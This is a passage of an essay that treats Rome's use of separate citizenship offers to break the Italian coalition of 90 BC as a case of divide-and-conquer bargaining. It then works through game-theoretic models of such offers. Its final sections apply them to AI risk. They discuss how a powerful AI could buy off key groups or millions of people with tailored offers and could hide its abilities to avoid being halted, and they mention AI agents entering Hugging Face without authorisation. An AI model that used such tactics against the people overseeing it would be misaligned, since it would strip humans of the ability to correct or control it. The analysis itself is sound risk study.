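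Some of the listed peoples were also divided internally. Minatius Magius, from the town of Aeclanum, raised a legion of his fellow Hirpini to fight for Rome, although Aeclanum had joined the revolt. Historians know about him only because his descendant Velleius Paterculus was proud of him. Pinna, a town of the Vestini, stayed loyal while its neighbours rebelled. Diodorus says the Italians brought the town's children before the walls and killed them when their fathers refused to surrender. Jessica Clark, in another chapter of Armstrong and Fronda's collection, compares this with a story by Valerius Maximus in which a Roman commander besieges Pinna and threatens to kill the father of a young defender. The town may have changed sides or split, or one of the stories may be wrong.

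Fronda thinks these rebels were much more united than Hannibal's Italian allies. Bradley agrees that they were better prepared, but suspects that they look more united partly because no account as detailed as Livy's survives to show their quarrels. He describes the war as more like a series of small civil wars than a simple fight between Rome and Italy. The common council and army were still a real change, because the evidence for them doesn't depend on gaps in the surviving accounts.

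### Did the rebels want citizenship or independence?

Christopher Dart's *The Social War, 91 to 88 BCE* (2016) divides modern opinion on the rebels' aims into three positions. The traditional view is that they fought for Roman citizenship. Henrik Mouritsen argues that they came to want an independent state and an end to Roman rule. Mommsen and Arthur Keaveney take a middle position, in which the allies first asked for citizenship, then fought for independence once the war began, and accepted citizenship when they were losing.

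Mouritsen's view would explain why the allies set up a government at Corfinium. People who wanted to become Romans had no obvious need for a capital, a senate and consuls of their own. Some rebels also fought on after Rome offered citizenship, and late in the war they asked Mithridates, king of Pontus on the Black Sea, to invade Italy. A speech in a Roman handbook of rhetoric from about this time accuses the allies of planning to destroy Rome.

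Mouritsen also suspects that Livy's account of the Latin War reflects conditions in 91 BC. According to the encyclopedia article *Social War (91–87 BC)*, the idea is that the Italians may have wanted what Livy's Latins demand, a fixed share of Rome's magistracies and senate seats, rather than ordinary citizenship or separation. This is only a suggestion, because it relies on a probably invented speech set in 340 BC as evidence for events 250 years later.

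The argument that the allies fought for citizenship relies on evidence closer to the war. Cicero, who served in the Roman army as a young man, recalled a meeting between the consul Gnaeus Pompeius Strabo and the Marsian general Vettius Scato. Scato called himself a friend by choice and an enemy by necessity, and Cicero says the allies wanted to join the Roman state, not to take it from the Romans. Appian reports that even after the massacre at Asculum, the rebels sent envoys to complain that Rome refused citizenship to people who had helped build its empire. The senate answered that they could send envoys again if they repented.

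Bradley finds it implausible that the allies had little interest in citizenship. He discounts the speech about destroying Rome as propaganda from a prosecution of the allies' supposed friends. He warns against overrating the independence the allies had to lose, since a small Umbrian town could do very little that Rome disliked. He thinks the allies may have planned to withdraw their cooperation and negotiate under arms, and then found themselves in a war to the death. He does not think one aim explains every community, and suggests looking for local motives.

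Bradley's account is the most convincing, because it explains why the rebels both asked for citizenship and built a state. They needed a treasury and a joint command to fight Rome, whatever their aims. The coins and the capital therefore do not prove that they wanted permanent separation, though some probably did by the end. The Samnites fought longest, while the Marsi, whose leader had been Drusus's guest, made peace earlier. Rome could use these differences to split the rebels, because citizenship would satisfy only some of them.

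### How Rome used citizenship to break the coalition

The first year of fighting went badly for Rome. The consul Publius Rutilius Lupus died in battle, and Aesernia fell. Late in 90 BC, news of the war stirred up the Etruscans and Umbrians, and the senate feared that enemies would surround the city. Rome was so short of men that it enrolled freed slaves to guard the coast.

The senate then offered citizenship to the allies who had stayed loyal. The consul Lucius Julius Caesar carried the measure, which historians call the Julian law. Velleius implies that Rome extended the same reward to those who laid down their arms early, but the law's exact terms do not survive. Appian says the offer made the loyal allies more loyal, steadied those who were wavering and weakened the enemy's resolve by giving them hope of the same treatment.

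He also says that the Italians on the Adriatic side sent 15,000 men across the mountains to help the Etruscans, not knowing that Etruria had accepted Rome's offer. Pompeius Strabo killed 5,000 of them. The rest tried to get home through the winter, living on acorns, and half of them died. The rebels had exchanged hostages with one another, but apparently not with the Etruscans, who had joined late and could leave as soon as Rome gave them what they wanted.

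Rome used force as well as the offer. According to Livy's summaries, Roman commanders defeated the Umbrians and the Etruscans, and Bradley believes there was a short but serious revolt, though not in every town. Some allies did not want to become Roman. Cicero mentions long arguments at Heraclea and Naples, where many people preferred the freedom they had under their unusually good treaties.

In 89 BC two tribunes carried the Plautian-Papirian law. According to Cicero, it offered citizenship to people enrolled in federate states who were living in Italy and who registered with a praetor at Rome within sixty days. An individual could therefore apply without waiting for his city to act. The American Numismatic Society oversimplifies the law by describing it as a grant to the allies who had rebelled. Historians disagree about how many former rebels it helped, and most former rebels probably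 became citizens under later measures.

Meanwhile, Roman armies were forcing the rebels to surrender one people at a time. Pompeius Strabo subdued the Marsi, Marrucini and Vestini. In the south, Lucius Cornelius Sulla gave the people of Aeclanum an hour to decide whether to surrender, and had wood piled against their wooden walls while they decided. He plundered the town because it yielded only when the walls were burning, but Appian says he spared other Hirpinian towns that gave themselves up, so a town had good reason to surrender before its neighbours did.

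After the Marsi went over to Rome, the remaining rebels moved their capital from Corfinium to Aesernia. Diodorus says they made Silo chief commander and armed some 20,000 freed slaves. They appealed to Mithridates, who replied that he would come when he had finished conquering Asia. Silo died in battle in 88 BC, and by then only groups of Samnites and Lucanians were still holding out.

### Ten tribes at the end of the queue

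Rome gave the new citizens the vote but arranged the voting so that it counted for little. According to Appian, the Romans feared being outvoted in the 35 existing tribes, each of which had one vote, so they put the new citizens into ten extra tribes that voted last. If 23 of the old tribes agreed, they had a majority of the 45 and could settle a question before the Italians voted. Bradley gives the number of new tribes as eight or ten, since the sources differ, and with eight the old tribes would have needed 22.

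The Latins enrolled in 332 BC were few enough for Rome to absorb without much effect on its elections, but Appian says the new citizens of the 80s BC far outnumbered the old.

Appian is unsure whether the Italians failed to notice the trick or were content at first with what they had. In 88 BC the tribune Publius Sulpicius proposed to spread the Italians through all the tribes. Old and new citizens fought in the streets with sticks and stones, and Sulpicius got his law through by violence. The law was part of a deal to give Marius the command against Mithridates, which Sulla already held. Sulla marched his army on Rome and cancelled Sulpicius's laws. His opponents took the city the next year, and Bradley thinks they probably then gave the Italians their places in the 35 tribes. Even so, no census properly counted most of the new citizens until 70 BC.

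### Division or victory?

Rome split the coalition by offering citizenship. It made the offer first to allies who had not joined the revolt, which kept the Latins loyal and won over the Etruscans before the rebels could reach them. Each rebel community then had to decide whether to keep fighting for something it might get by stopping. Rome never recognised Italia or negotiated a common settlement with its senate.

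Rome had refused the allies citizenship for more than thirty years, and the senate offered it only when it was short of soldiers and afraid of a wider revolt. In 338 BC Rome had chosen a different status for each city, but now it gave nearly all the free people of Italy south of the Po the same one. If most of the rebels wanted citizenship, they got it, though only after a terrible war, and their votes counted for little until well into the 80s BC. Mouritsen argues that they wanted independence. If so, they lost, because their cities became *municipia* of the Roman state.

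The loyal allies fared best. The people of Tibur and Praeneste became citizens without fighting Rome, and they would probably have waited much longer if the Marsi had not rebelled. Some rebels also did well later. Pompeius Strabo paraded a captive from Asculum named Ventidius Bassus through Rome in his triumph of 89 BC. Bassus later became a Roman general and celebrated his own triumph about fifty years after Strabo's.

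## Why can separate offers defeat a group that would gain by holding together?

The Italian rebels of 91 BC had a common government and army, yet Rome broke up their coalition with offers that each community could accept on its own. Economists and political scientists have studied why such offers can work even when every member of a group would be better off if all refused.

### An invented example

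Suppose a strong power wants three cities, A, B and C, to submit, and we score how well off each city ends up. If all three resist, each scores 10. If only two resist, those two score 4 each, and a city that resists alone scores 0. A city that submits on the ordinary terms scores 3.

The cities do best by resisting together, which gives them 30 in all. But a city that expects the other two to submit should submit as well, since 3 is better than 0. On the ordinary terms, then, the cities might all resist or all submit, depending on what each expects of the others. If they all submit, the strong power gains all three in return for terms worth 9 in total.

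If it does not want to rely on this, it can improve the terms for some of them.

| City | The most it can get by resisting | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, if B and C also resist | Just over 10 |
| B | 4, because A will submit | Just over 4 |
| C | 0, because A and B will submit | The ordinary 3 |

A does better by submitting, whatever the others do. B can work this out, so it compares its offer with the 4 it would get by resisting with C, and accepts. C is then alone and takes the ordinary terms. The three cities receive about 17 in total instead of 30. The strong power can announce all three offers on the same day, because the order matters only in the cities' reasoning.

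No city in the example is stupid or deceived. A ends up slightly better off than it would have been in a united resistance, and its choice leaves B and C about 13 worse off between them. The cities started out identical, so the inequality between A's good terms and C's poor ones came from the method of making separate offers. A historian who knew only the results might instead look for an old friendship with A or an offence by C.

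### The economics behind it

The economist Ilya Segal set out a general version of the problem in *Contracting with Externalities* (1999). One party makes offers to many others, and each of them cares about what the rest agree to. Economists call a deal's effect on people outside it an externality.

In one of Segal's cases, a dominant seller pays its customers to promise not to buy from a rival. The rival needs many customers to cover its costs, so each customer who signs makes it less likely to enter the market. The remaining customers then have less reason to hold out, because they have less chance of ever buying at a lower price.

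In Segal's model, the strong party keeps the total gain from all the deals, minus what the others could have got by refusing. It therefore profits from anything that makes refusal less attractive. If the strong power in the example could reduce the value of united resistance from 10 to 6 for each city, A would accept just over 6 and the total cost would fall to about 13. A ban on common councils might have this effect, since cities that cannot plan together usually fight less well.

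Marina Halac's lecture *Contracting for Coordination* (Boston University, 2024) gives an even smaller example. Two people each lose 1 if they both do what the strong party wants, and a person who does it alone loses 2. If the strong party pays each person 1, it is reasonable for both to agree, but also for both to refuse. To be certain that both will agree, the strong party has to pay one person 2, so that this person will agree whatever the other does, and then 1 is enough for the other.

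The same method works for larger groups. The strong party ranks the members and pays each one just enough to agree if everyone ranked higher agrees and everyone ranked lower refuses. Halac shows that no other scheme guarantees agreement for less, and that this one pays even identical members unequally. Lester Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, extends the idea to a large class of cases, including networks. He finds that ranking is still best for a strong party that is fairly pessimistic about how the members will behave, even if it does not expect the worst.

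When members differ in size, it can be cheaper to win over the largest first. Halac illustrates this with a firm that needs 30 units of capital from two investors, one with 20 and the other with 10. Each could earn a safe 10 per cent elsewhere, and the firm's chance of success is proportional to the capital it raises. If the large investor goes first, the firm must promise it 15 per cent, because with only 20 units the project would succeed two-thirds of the time. The small investor then accepts 10 per cent, and the firm pays 4 units in all. If the small investor went first, it would want 30 per cent, and the firm would pay 5.

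### From contracts to empires

In *Divide and Conquer*, the law professors Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010) apply similar ideas to politics and law, including imperialism. They regard the maxim as a loose name for several related mechanisms, which they sort using two standard games. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but each can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who doubts the others will join settles for the hare. The three cities are in this position when the strong power offers all of them the ordinary 3. In a repeated prisoners' dilemma, each player gains today by cheating but may lose the others' cooperation later.

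Posner and colleagues discuss how an outsider who would suffer if the players cooperated can interfere by sabotaging communication, paying bribes or imposing penalties. Rome did something like each of these in Latium and Campania. It banned most of the Latins' councils, gave Capua's horsemen citizenship and an income, and exiled the senators of Velitrae. Without a council, a city is less sure what its neighbours will do. A large enough bribe can make a city leave the group even when it is sure the others will stand firm.

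The political scientists Nexon and Wright (2007), in *What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate*, focus more on the structure that separate bargains create. In their account, an empire rules through local intermediaries and has a distinctive contract with each subject community. A reader's comment on Farrell's (2007) blog post, *Cooley on Nexon/Wright on Empires*, quotes their description of the ideal type as a "hub-and-spoke system of authority" without a rim, in which each subject is tied to the centre but not to the other subjects.

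Balance-of-power theorists expect weaker states to combine against a strong one. Nexon and Wright argue that divide and rule replaces this balancing inside an empire. They add that an empire has trouble justifying its different bargains to different audiences. Rome faced this problem in 204 BC, when senators complained that twelve Latin colonies had supplied no soldiers for years while obedient allies wore themselves out.

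In *The Foundations of Political Realism*, Poulshock (2019) also arrives at a hub-and-spoke network, which each power in his mathematical model would choose for itself. This only weakly supports the theory, because he assumes that powers prefer their rivals weak and divided, and he chose the model's settings because they seemed to produce the behaviour he wanted.

### When the method works

Unequal offers save the strong power money only if resisting is worth more to each member when others resist too. Sometimes a member gains more by resisting when the others have given in. A landowner on the route of a planned railway, for example, may do better by holding out after all the neighbours have sold, because the company then badly needs the last field. Halac shows that in such cases the strong power gains nothing from a ranking and can pay each member what that member would want if everyone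 else had agreed.

The strong power must also be free to offer different terms to different members, and the members must be unable to bind one another to refuse.

The members also need to know about one another's offers. B accepts just over 4 only because it knows that A has a better offer and will take it. If B had heard nothing and still expected A to resist, it would hold out for 10. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can succeed when they are public, but not when they are private and a member who gets a surprising offer does not revise its beliefs about the others' offers. A strong power that wants to divide a group may therefore have good reason to publish its terms.

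Finally, A has to trust the strong power to keep its offer. Once B and C have submitted, A would have to resist alone, so the strong power could cut A's terms to the ordinary 3. If A foresees this, even a very generous offer may not persuade it to leave the others. A sworn treaty gave a Roman ally some protection against such a cut.

### What would defeat it

The example also gives a rough measure of the main countermeasures. Each row of the table changes one thing and shows the lowest offers that would still make every city certain to submit. Each offer must be slightly above the figure shown, except where C takes the ordinary 3.

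| Change to the example | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| An outside power guarantees any city that resists at least 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Every city must receive the best terms given to any | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| B and C can pay A to stay | 23 | 4 | 3 | 30 |
| A city that submits forfeits a pledge worth 8 | 18 | 12 | 8 | 38 |

The table leaves out talks between the cities because they would not change these offers. A council could stop the cities from giving in out of mutual fear, and the strong power could then no longer hope to get all three for 9. But A would still do better by accepting just over 10, however well it understood the others' intentions.

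*Contracts and externalities* (Genicot and Ray, 2006) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general model, in which each member who stays free is better off when more of the others do too. The strong party wins even though the model assumes that the members never fail to coordinate. In Genicot and Ray's 2003 working paper, the strong party first makes good offers to several members at once, then approaches the rest one at a time with terms close to the worst they could have had by refusing. On this theory, common councils would have made Rome's task harder but would not have been enough to protect the Latins.

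Outside support helps most when it reaches a city that would otherwise be alone. The guarantee in the table raises the offer needed to win over B and C, but not A. To remove the saving altogether, the outside power would have to guarantee 10 to every city, regardless of which others resisted. Hannibal was far too weak to do this. He could protect a rebel city while his army was nearby, but he could not be at Capua and Arpi at once.

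A rule of equal terms would prevent the separate low offers to B and C. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal 2003) studies what happens if a strong party may not offer different contracts to different people, or may not steer them all toward the outcome it prefers. Both prohibitions reduce agreement when people are more willing to agree if others do. Otherwise they have little or no effect. The three cities would need something like both protections, because under equal terms alone the strong power could still offer everyone 3 and hope that they panicked.

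The Cassian treaty's ban on changes without everyone's consent could have served a similar purpose, yet Rome absorbed Tusculum in 381 BC. Such a rule protects a group only if its members are willing and able to enforce it against the stronger party. Terms that are equal on paper can also differ in value. For example, the right to vote in person at Rome was more useful to a rich man from Tibur than to a shepherd in Lucania.

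B and C could also try to outbid the strong power. If A leaves, B falls from 10 to about 4 and C from 10 to 3, a combined loss of about 13, so together they could offer A up to that much to stay. But A would have to trust them to keep their promise, and they would have to agree on their shares while the strong power was making offers to them too.

If the cities exchange binding pledges, the strong power has to offer each one more, to make up for the pledge it would lose. With a pledge worth 8, the offers would have to total 38, which is more than the cities could gain by resisting together. This is presumably why the Italian rebels exchanged hostages in 91 BC. But if A and B have already gone over to the strong power, C may have little to fear from them as holders of its pledge, so the table probably overstates the offer C would require.

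A large group may be unable to meet and swear a common oath. *Contractual Chains* examines whether agreements between pairs can bind the group instead, by linking people who never deal with each other directly. Most of the Latin cities lost the ties they could have used to build such a chain.

Members who expect to need one another again can punish a deserter later, which is how players sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoners' dilemma. But repeated dealings also help the strong party. Genicot and Ray find that when it can keep approaching the same people, they can sometimes hold it off for a while but must eventually give in. Patient members can delay longer, but they still end up clearly worse off than if all had stayed free.

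### How well does the theory fit Rome?

The settlement of 338 BC fits the theory badly, because Rome was imposing terms on cities it had already beaten. The consuls had stormed the cities or accepted their surrender, and had garrisoned them. Every city was in C's position, and Rome did not need to offer anything to win their consent. The theory would fit better if Livy had recorded a good offer to Lanuvium while Tibur was still fighting, but he says only that the consuls took one city after another.

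Historians also cannot rank the terms of 338 BC as the theory requires. A plainly gets the best bargain in the example, but it is uncertain whether Lanuvium's citizenship was better than Tibur's independence. If Oakley is right that incorporation was usually a punishment, Lanuvium did worse. The senate may also have had other reasons for treating the cities differently, such as their distance from Rome and Rome's need for soldiers and taxes.

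Tibur comes closest to a city that Rome gave a concession in exchange for cooperation. Salmon thought that annexation would have kept Tibur on the edge of revolt, so Rome may have left it independent in return for future peace. But this is a modern reconstruction of the senators' reasoning, and Rome took land from Tibur at the same time.

The theory is more useful for the years after the settlement, when each community could compare its existing terms with what it might gain from a revolt. Lanuvium had citizenship to lose, so Tibur could not count on its help, and without Lanuvium a revolt was less promising for Praeneste too. Rome could therefore keep them apart without making new offers.

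In 209 BC the Latins and allies who wanted to refuse to send Rome soldiers needed nearly everyone to join them. By publicly thanking the eighteen colonies that obeyed, the Romans made it clear that there would be no general refusal. But public thanks are a very small reward, and several of the eighteen needed Roman soldiers for their own safety, so they may have needed little inducement to agree.

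The theory's main condition, which the three-city example assumes, is that all the cities would gain by holding together. This was probably not true in Campania after the battle of Cannae. Once Capua had joined Hannibal, revolt became less attractive to Naples and Nola, because his victory would have strengthened their old rival.

The offers of 90 BC fit this example best. The rebels were still fighting, and each community's chances depended on how many others fought on. Rome offered citizenship first to the loyal allies, above all the Latins, who could have made the revolt far more dangerous. Once they and the Etruscans had accepted, the remaining rebels had fewer possible partners. The 15,000 men who crossed the mountains to help the Etruscans had not heard that they had accepted, just as B might not have heard about A's offer.

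Rome's success was incomplete, since some Samnites and Lucanians were still fighting in 88 BC, after most of the other rebels had made peace. Modern evidence would lead one to expect this. *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede* (Cunningham 2011) finds that states make concessions to divided separatist movements much more often than to united ones, but that concessions to united movements seem to settle disputes better.

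Nearly all the free people of Italy south of the Po eventually received citizenship, so Rome did not win over the last communities with a small offer. These terms are closer to the equal-terms row of the table than to the example. Rome could accept them partly because many Romans found a way to reduce the offer's value after the allies had accepted it. They put the new citizens in extra tribes that voted last, which is the kind of cut that A has to fear once B and C have submitted.

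## Could humans bargaining with a powerful AI keep a common position?

In 90 BC Rome weakened the Italian coalition with an offer that each community could accept on its own. People might find it just as hard to stay united against a very capable artificial intelligence (AI), or against the company or government that controls one. Three works by AI researchers and philosophers address parts of this problem, but none bases its argument on the Latins. Writers on AI risk more often cite the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, where Cortés found allies among peoples the Aztecs had subdued and Pizarro exploited an Inca civil war.

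### Workers against AI companies

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) comes closest to the Roman problem, but both sides in its model are human, and no AI has aims of its own or negotiates for itself. A "pro-human movement" of artists, writers and other workers wants to limit AI to uses that help people in their jobs. Its opponents, mainly AI companies and their backers, want to use AI to replace workers, without such limits.

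In the model, the conflict is a series of battles along a line. Each side has one or more parts, and a victory moves the front one part deeper into the other side's territory. A side loses when the front has passed through all its parts. If the companies' side is *s* times as strong overall and has *n* parts, and the movement has *m* parts, the odds against the movement in any one battle are *sm* to *n*. Splitting up therefore lets the movement survive more defeats but makes each defeat more likely. The extra parts can help against a weak opponent, but Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity gives the best chance against a strong enough one.

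Suppose the companies' side is four times as strong and has ten parts. By Park and Tegmark's formula, a united movement wins about 60 per cent of the time. Its chance falls to 39 per cent if it splits in two and to under 8 per cent if it splits in three.

Unity has a price, however. Each member has to pay something now, for example by supporting a strike in another trade, and any member can veto the arrangement. A member agrees only if the improvement in the movement's chances, multiplied by the value of winning, is worth more than the payment. Park and Tegmark derive five reasons why a member might refuse:

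- Myopic members care too little about the future.
- Naive members underestimate how much a defeat would hurt them.
- Collaborationist members expect to gain if the other side wins.
- Defeatist members think the other side will win whatever they do.
- Complacent members think it will lose whatever they do.

Defeatists and complacent members both conclude, for opposite reasons, that unity would make no difference. Park and Tegmark worry most about the gap between people whose work AI is already replacing and those whose work it may replace later. Artists suing AI companies, for instance, had trouble finding lawyers, who did not yet see AI as a threat to their own profession. Hollywood's screenwriters acted earlier. They struck for 146 days in 2023 and won protections against AI, which Park and Tegmark think helped the actors' union get its own deal.

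The historical evidence is thin, and Park and Tegmark call it preliminary. They describe three military campaigns. In 1796–97, Napoleon's 38,000 men beat 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians in turn. The Ottomans divided their armies and lost the First Balkan War, and 36,000 British troops routed 150,000 Italians in North Africa. Park and Tegmark add two publicity campaigns by packaging and plastics companies, which in their view split environmentalists over litter and recycling. The divided side did badly in all five cases, so they give no measure of how often united sides also lose. The Ottoman and Italian armies were also badly spread out by their own commanders, and each served a single government, so nobody on the losing side had to decide whether to stay in a coalition.

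The model also leaves out the method Rome used in 90 BC, because the companies cannot offer one member better terms than another. The member most like a city with a good offer is a collaborationist, whose expectations the model takes as given. The model is better at explaining why people might not join a common defence than how an opponent could get them to leave one by offering better terms.

### What humans could withhold

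*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) considers a bargain in which the AI is itself a party. It examines the hope that humans and AI will always need each other and so will both keep gaining from cooperation, a relationship biologists call mutualism. Mohseni objects that a bargain guarantees each party only what it would get if the talks failed. For humans, that could be less than they had before AI existed, so they might reasonably accept a peaceful agreement that left them worse off than if they had never built it. Tibur was in this position after 338 BC, when it kept its independence on terms better than another war but worse than what it had before.

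Humans have two kinds of leverage in the model. An AI may need things humans supply, such as labour, computer chips and electricity, and humans may be able to damage it if the talks fail. Mohseni measures each as a fraction of the most the AI could produce. An AI that does not care about people will leave them as well off as before only if the two fractions add up to more than the share of resources people need to stay that well off.

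As a made-up example, suppose people need 20 per cent of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI could produce only 70 per cent of its full output without them, their cooperation is worth 30 per cent to it, which leaves room for a deal they would like. If it could produce 95 per cent without them, their cooperation is worth only 5 per cent, and they would get such a deal only if they could also destroy more than another 15 per cent of its output. Even when there is room for a good deal, an AI with enough bargaining power could give people only what it needed to keep them working.

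Mohseni's result about competing suppliers is the most relevant to whether people need a common position. If an AI can get what it needs from any of several similar groups, the groups undercut one another, and each ends up no better off than without a deal. A coalition that controlled the whole supply could avoid this. Rome benefited from this kind of competition in 209 BC, when the loyal Latin colonies offered extra soldiers.

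Humanity may not have leverage as a whole. If an AI depends on advanced chips, whoever controls the chips has the power to bargain. Everyone else then depends on how that group treats them, much as Capua's commoners depended on a bargain that suited its horsemen.

Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will need people less and they will be less able to harm it. The argument fails if new kinds of work that only humans can do keep appearing. Mohseni also accepts that people without leverage would be no worse off if an AI could get what it wanted without taking anything they have. And an AI that cared enough about human welfare would treat people well without being bargained with. Researchers call giving an AI such goals alignment, and Mohseni's main conclusion is that mutual need cannot replace it.

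### Promises from a growing power

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, considers a possible war between humanity and AIs of roughly comparable power. He leaves out far stronger AIs because they would not bargain with humans, just as people do not bargain with ants.

Goldstein starts from a standard theory of war. Fighting destroys some of what both sides want, so both would usually prefer some peaceful division. If each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each can expect 40 per cent from fighting. Both do better under any peaceful split that gives each more than that.

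He gives three main reasons why humans and AIs might still fight, or fight without restraint. They might disagree about who would win, because nobody can measure an AI's abilities reliably and there has never been such a war. The AI might be growing so fast that humans could not trust it to keep to an agreement later. And if fighting broke out, the two sides might not find obvious limits to respect, since an AI may have no cities or civilians that it wants the other side to spare.

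If the Latins fought Rome to keep their independence while they still could, the Latin War was what Goldstein calls a preventive war. A declining power fights such a war because it expects worse terms later. The Latins' defeat brought them worse terms immediately.

A growing AI would also find it harder to win people over one at a time, because a government could not count on it to honour a generous offer once it was stronger. If its promises were not credible, it would have to provide benefits upfront that it could not easily take back, such as money or medicines, and people would have less reason to refuse those.

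Mohseni recommends binding an AI to future terms while people can still halt its development, because any later commitment would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. But people would have to know when to halt it, and even an AI that meant well might gain by hiding its abilities if people were likely to stop any AI they knew to be highly capable.

Goldstein mostly treats humanity as one side, so he explains why talks between humans and AIs could fail but not how humans would agree on what to say. He proposes measuring AI abilities better, capping how fast they improve, and giving AIs a place in democratic institutions. A cap would first need something like a common position, because a country that ignored it could pull ahead of those that complied.

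### Who would be Rome?

The comparison with Latium changes a good deal depending on who takes Rome's part. The offers in this table are invented.

| In Rome's place | A possible separate offer | Main difference from Rome |
|---|---|---|
| One AI with its own goals | Cheap medicines for a country that stays out of a ban on new data centres | It might stop needing anything from people |
| Several AIs with different goals | Competing bids for one country's electricity | People could play one bidder against another |
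| A company or government with an obedient AI | Early access for firms that stop supporting regulation | Its leaders are people, subject to laws and to pressure from others |

The last of these is the easiest to imagine, because companies and governments already make such bargains. Park and Tegmark describe this case, and Mohseni agrees that if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it. But then the stronger side is part of humanity, so by definition humans cannot all hold a single position against it.

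The other two cases are still hypothetical, although AI systems have begun to act together without permission. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a large number of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got into the software-sharing platform Hugging Face without authorisation in July 2026, though the agents were not negotiating with anyone.

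The Latin case may be too encouraging a guide to bargaining with a powerful AI that has its own goals. Rome needed soldiers, so it had a reason to leave even defeated cities with something to lose, and it could make former enemies Roman citizens. An AI that no longer needed people would not have that reason to be generous.

### Who could sign for humanity?

The Latins had a council that could agree on an answer to Rome, and two praetors to deliver it. Today, national governments can sign agreements for their citizens and companies can sign for themselves, but no institution can accept or reject an AI's terms for all of humanity. An agreement between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would come closest to a joint position.

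In late 2026 the United States and China had agreed to little beyond holding talks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the talks would take place by November. The two countries also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the purpose in nearly the same words, as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. But the White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

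US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also warned against illusions about their differences. Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that might restrain the technology at the same summit.

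The most specific result was about weapons. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That is one side's description of a spoken understanding. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

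Six American developers also signed a joint commitment on 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page. They promised to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, have internal teams and outside auditors check the monitoring, and give an independent committee of each company's board the power to enforce fixes. Signing was voluntary, and Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

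On 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They set 31 January 2027 as the date for minimum internal standards and the target for the first board reviews. The companies at the meeting were SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, all American.

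None of this would do much to stop an AI, or a company that controlled one, from making separate deals. The incident channel could help governments compare what they had seen, which would give some protection against panic and false rumours. The accord commits companies to checking their own models. But neither country has promised to insist on equal terms or given the other a pledge that it would forfeit by accepting a separate offer. In late 2026, humans had the beginnings of a common council like the Latins', but no oath or hostages to hold its members to their decisions.

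Some writers on AI safety hope that AI could supply the missing enforcement. Rival states often fail to make deals that would benefit both because neither can trust the other to keep its word. An AI that both sides had inspected might monitor an agreement, handle secret information safely and punish whoever broke it. Small agreements could then grow into larger ones. If this worked, governments could bind one another far more firmly than the Italian rebels could by exchanging hostages.

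An AI enforcer would be an odd solution if the common threat were also an AI, though, just as it would have been odd for the Latins to ask Rome to guard their hostages. The governments would need an enforcer they had good reason to trust, and they would have to set it up before any government or AI became strong enough to ignore it. An enforceable deal could also be bad for most people, since it would reflect the interests of whoever held power when it was made. A few leaders could use it to secure their own position permanently.

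### Millions of offers at once

Rome dealt with cities and peoples, usually through their leading men. It made no large-scale offer to individuals until 89 BC. An AI could talk to millions of people at once and adjust its terms to each of them. Park and Tegmark expect AI products, including artificial companions, to learn users' preferences in great detail and make people dependent before they can organise. They are describing commercial products, but the same methods would suit an AI negotiating terms of surrender.

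Whether an AI would try to buy off millions of people depends on what they could withhold. One office worker's refusal would barely affect it. It would gain more from winning over the far smaller number of people who run chip factories, power grids and armies, and it could approach them much as Rome approached the magistrates of Capua or Naples. Mass offers would matter more in democracies, where voters can remove a government that turns down a popular deal. An AI that gave half the voters something they valued might break up a coalition of governments without offering the governments anything.

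Making offers privately could work against the AI, since people would not know what others had accepted. But the AI could tell each person that most of their neighbours had already agreed, and few could check. In 209 BC, by contrast, the Roman consuls had to sound out eighteen delegations before they could announce that those colonies were loyal.

### Before any defeat

Humans, unlike the Latins of 338 BC, have not been defeated. They still run the factories, power stations and armies on which AI systems depend, and they can agree on terms with one another before any AI is strong enough to dictate them. They are more like the Latins of 341 BC, who still had their council and supplied half of the joint army.

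That advantage is real, but it may be gone before anyone decides to use it. The Latins had been losing ground to Rome for decades before the war, and people could lose their leverage even less noticeably. A country that let AI run its electricity supply to save money would not have surrendered to anyone, but it might later find that switching the AI off would do too much harm. For this reason, Mohseni suggests tracking how much AI still depends on people as well as how capable it is.

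The Latins also knew who their opponent was. People disagree about whether AI will ever be such a threat. Many expect to benefit from it, and some of them may be right. They have no obvious reason to join a coalition against it. Campania was similarly divided after Cannae, when Naples and Nola preferred Rome to a victory for Hannibal that would have strengthened Capua. Governments that fear each other more than they fear AI could make the same choice.

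### Could humans divide the AIs instead?

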